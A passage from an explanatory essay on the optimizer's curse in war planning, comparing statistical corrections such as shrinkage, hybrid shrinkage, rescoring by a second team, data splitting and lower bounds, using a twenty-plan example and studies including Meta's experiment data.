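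But the scores might be higher because the neighbour is weak and every plan really is better by 0.05. The top plan would then be worth 0.44, and a planner who shrank her estimate towards the outside figure would be wrong. The scores are the same in both cases, so she has to decide from other evidence whether her staff is optimistic or her neighbour is vulnerable.

### Learning the prior from the options

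Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the options themselves. The version that Berman and colleagues tested uses the average of all the estimates as the prior mean m. The variance of the estimates should be about t² + s², so subtracting the known error variance s² gives an estimate of the prior variance t².

This calculation is very unreliable for a general staff with only a few plans. The planner's twenty scores should have a variance of about 0.0125, and subtracting the error variance of 0.01 would give the correct t² of 0.0025. But the variance of twenty scores can differ a lot from its expected value by chance. About three times in ten it comes out below 0.01, and the planner will conclude that her plans are all equally good. With five plans, this happens nearly half the time. She would need about 200 plans before the typical error in her estimate of t² fell to half the true value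 of t². Berman and colleagues give the same warning about small numbers of options, and add that shrinking towards the group average undervalues an option that is far better than the rest.

Hierarchical methods add another layer to the prior by treating the options as members of a group, such as plans against one enemy, whose average is itself uncertain. Smith and Winkler suggested one that shrinks the estimates towards a point between the outside prior mean and the average of the estimates. This is a reasonable compromise when a planner can't tell whether high estimates reflect an optimistic staff or a weak enemy, but someone must still decide how much weight each average gets.

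Senn shows how much can depend on that decision. In his example the outside prior mean is 0, the best of 100 drugs scores 3, and the other 99 average 1. If drugs in the same group are no more alike than any others, the best one's corrected value is 2. If they all have the same true effect, it is about 1. If they are only a little alike, it is slightly above 2, because the other drugs' average of 1 suggests that the whole group is better than the outside prior mean of 0. A statistician can't tell from a single group's scores how much groups differ, and so could defend any of these answers.

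The best test of shrinkage on real decisions comes from the technology company Meta, which runs thousands of experiments that show some people a changed product and others the old one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of estimating a change's effect: the raw estimate, ordinary shrinkage, which uses the same k for all experiments of equal precision, and their own hybrid. The hybrid replaces t² in the formula with a quarter of the sum of t² and the squared gap between the experiment's estimate and the prior mean. It therefore shrinks an estimate close to the prior mean more than ordinary shrinkage does, and hardly shrinks one that is very far from it.

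In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage had no bias even among the experiments that passed a test for success, as Dawid's argument implies, and no other method did better. When a few of the true effects were much larger than a bell curve would produce, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction. The hybrid method did better than the raw estimates in every setting where the prior was wrong.

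Mudd and colleagues then tested each method on 167 real experiments that the company had repeated on new samples of people, measuring how far its estimates were from the repeats' results. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 per cent and the hybrid by 21 per cent. The real gains are probably larger, because the repeats also contain random error that no method could predict. However, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in a shorter paper with the same title, report that the raw estimates' 90 per cent intervals were correct 92 per cent of the time. Severe selection would have made them wrong more often, so these experiments may have been an easy case.

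In the twenty-plan example, the hybrid gives a typical top plan a value of 0.46, and the planner attacks by mistake about 25 per cent of the time, which is much worse than ordinary shrinkage with the right prior. But if her staff came up with a plan truly worth 0.70, which her prior treats as practically impossible, she would recognise it about 85 per cent of the time using the hybrid. Under ordinary shrinkage she would accept it only if it scored above 1.10, which would almost never happen.

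### Corrections that need no prior

The best correction depends on what the decision maker wants it for. Berman and colleagues compared methods on seven measures, covering how well each method estimates the true values of the chosen option and the best option, and how much value the decision maker loses by choosing wrongly. No method was best on all seven. Splitting the data gave the least biased forecasts when the options were nearly equal, while the raw estimates were best for every purpose when one option was clearly better. In a simulation modelled on a commercial testing platform, where most changes have no effect, shrinkage had the smallest squared errors.

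A government choosing between an attack and a settlement is like a company deciding whether to replace a well-tested product. Berman and colleagues point out that removing bias tends to make estimates more variable, which can leave such a company unable to say with confidence whether switching is worthwhile. That may be an acceptable result for a government, because the case for attacking is weak if a careful analysis can't show that an attack is better than a settlement.

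The simplest correction that does not require a prior is to have a new team score the chosen plan. The new team's errors did not affect the choice, so they average zero for the chosen plan. In the twenty-plan example, the new score averages 0.39. If the planner attacks only when the plan beats the settlement on both scores, she attacks about 14 per cent of the time instead of 85.

Choosing plans by their second score is another selection, though. The plans that pass have new scores averaging 0.56 but are worth about 0.42, so when she attacks she is almost as overoptimistic as before. If the staff sends up its next-best plan whenever one fails the check, the protection soon disappears.

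If there is no time for new analysis, the staff can split its existing evidence, for example by using half of its simulation runs to choose a plan and the other half to value it. Each half is noisier than the full set, so in the example the plan she picks would be worth 0.38 on average instead of 0.39. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two answers.

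Gelman's post, *The optimizer's curse*, mentions another remedy, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst treats the scores as the true payoffs, adds new random errors to them, picks the option with the highest result, and records how far that result exceeds the option's original score. She repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess, which estimates the curse, from the original top score. The correction tends to be too small, because the scores are more spread out than the true payoffs and the curse is weaker among options that differ more. In the twenty-plan example, it removes about three quarters of the expected disappointment and leaves an average value of 0.43.

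The planner could also act on a cautious lower bound, such as the score minus two error spreads. The accurate plan then scores 0.49 and the noisy one 0.30, the same ranking that shrinkage gives. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly recommends examining the most promising options hardest, trying to show that they are not as good as they look, and then penalising whatever uncertainty remains. But a fixed margin doesn't adjust to the number of plans or to how good plans usually are. A margin of two error spreads allows a mistaken attack 2 per cent of the time with twenty plans and 16 per cent of the time with 200. A planner who subtracts a margin from attacks but not from an equally uncertain settlement also favours peace whatever the evidence.

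The table compares these rules. The last column shows how often the plan truly worth 0.70 would pass, assuming the staff has found it.

| Rule | Average value she puts on the top plan | Mistaken attacks with twenty ordinary plans | Accepts a plan truly worth 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.56 | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary shrinkage, correct prior | 0.39 | almost never | almost never |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.46 | 25% | 85% |
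| Score minus two error spreads | 0.36 | 2% | 50% |
| Second score by a new team | 0.39 | 14% | 96% |

A second score does best at telling good plans from ordinary ones because it adds information, while the other rules only reinterpret existing scores. A government that can wait for a second score should probably get one first, and could then shrink the average of the two.

Limiting the number of plans is a poor substitute for shrinkage. To get mistaken attacks below 10 per cent in the example, the leader would have to allow only one plan. Her staff can also evade a limit by repeatedly revising the permitted plan, and she may never see the one plan worth having. If she shrinks correctly, extra plans do no harm. The best-looking of five is worth 0.38 on average, and the best-looking of twenty is worth 0.39.

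### Where a prior for war could come from

Companies like Meta can learn a prior from thousands of past experiments, but wars are few and unlike one another. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, says that establishing a bell-curve prior for drugs from data would take dozens of true effects, and perhaps hundreds or thousands. In a 2013 post, he simulated samples from a known bell curve, and even 100 values gave a poor picture of its shape. His simulation used exact true values, which we don't have for past wars because each war has one result, which depends partly on luck.

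Suppose a historian found thirty comparable attacks, about half of them successful. Their average payoff would be uncertain by about 0.09 either way, more than half the gap between a typical attack and the settlement in the planner's example. The historian could not learn t from the win-loss record, because a mixture of good and bad plans can produce as many victories as a set of equal ones. If he also had the estimates that governments made before each attack, he could measure k directly, without a prior, as the extra success that goes with a higher estimate. But with estimates as noisy as the planner's, he would need about 500 wars to measure k to within 0.2 either way, which is as large as k itself.

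The record also covers only attacks that someone chose to launch. If planners have any skill, these were better on average than the plans they rejected. The planner's chosen plans are worth 0.39 on average and her typical plans 0.35. If she used 0.39 as her prior mean, she would value a plan that scored 0.56 at 0.42 instead of 0.39. That error is small compared with valuing the plan at 0.56.

Fearon's model gives a starting estimate without historical data. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.15, the two sides' payoffs add up to 0.70, so a government with no idea which side is stronger should expect 0.35. It can then adjust this estimate using evidence about relative strength from outside the plans, such as the size of the two armies. The estimate of the costs may be too low, but it is easier to check than a prediction of victory.

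Exercises and war games could help a staff estimate s, the typical size of the errors in its scores. If two separate teams scored the same plans, the staff would learn how much its scores vary by chance. It would learn more by comparing its quick scores with long simulations, but this would not reveal errors that the simulations share with the scores.

Since people will disagree about the prior, it may be more useful to calculate which priors would justify the attack. If the estimation errors have a spread of 0.10 and the plans' true values have a spread of 0.05, a plan that scores 0.56 beats a settlement worth 0.50 only if the prior mean is above 0.485. An official who favours the attack must therefore argue that plans of this kind are, on average, almost as good as settling. Colleagues can dispute that claim without understanding the combat model, and the official can't use the plan's score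 to support it.

### Rivals and real threats

Shrinkage corrects for noise in a government's own estimates, but it does not account for what a rival's choice reveals. In the oil-field auction, the bidders knew nothing about the field's value before they estimated it, so the prior is very wide and shrinkage leaves an estimate of $100 million unchanged. A bidder who wins against eight rivals should still value the field at only $92 million. In the poison gas example, a country with masks knows its average payoff from war exactly, so there is nothing to shrink, yet it would be making a mistake if it attacked a rival that is holding back. A government therefore needs to correct its estimates first and then consider what its rival's behaviour implies.

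Even so, shrinkage by one side can prevent many wars. When both staffs searched through twenty plans and took their scores at face value, mutual optimism occurred more than 90 per cent of the time. If one government shrinks its top score to about 0.39 and the other still believes its own, their combined demands exceed the value of the territory only about one time in five. But the government that shrinks its score will accept a much smaller share than before, and a rival that knows this may ask for more.

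A government can also shrink its estimates too much, for instance if the staff has already corrected its scores and the leader, not knowing this, corrects them again. Suppose a plan scores 0.60 with an error spread of 0.03. The right corrected value is 0.53, which is better than the settlement, but a second correction lowers it to 0.485 and the leader wrongly settles. To prevent this, staffs could report the raw score, the error spread and the prior separately.

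The mistake could be much more serious for a government under threat. Suppose that staying at peace without mobilising is usually worth 0.50, with a spread of 0.05, but the neighbour is secretly preparing an invasion and the true value of waiting has fallen to 0.20. The intelligence service reports 0.20, with an error spread of 0.10. Ordinary shrinkage raises this estimate to 0.44. If mobilising is worth 0.40, the leader waits and gets 0.20.

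The formula fails here because a bell-curve prior treats an invasion as impossible, when it is only rare. With the hybrid method, the planner would value waiting at 0.29 and mobilise. She would also respond to more false alarms, losing 0.10 each time if waiting was really worth 0.50, whereas she would lose 0.20 by missing the invasion. A prior for threats should therefore include a small chance of something very bad, which the planner can set by deciding how many false alarms she would accept to avoid missing one invasion.
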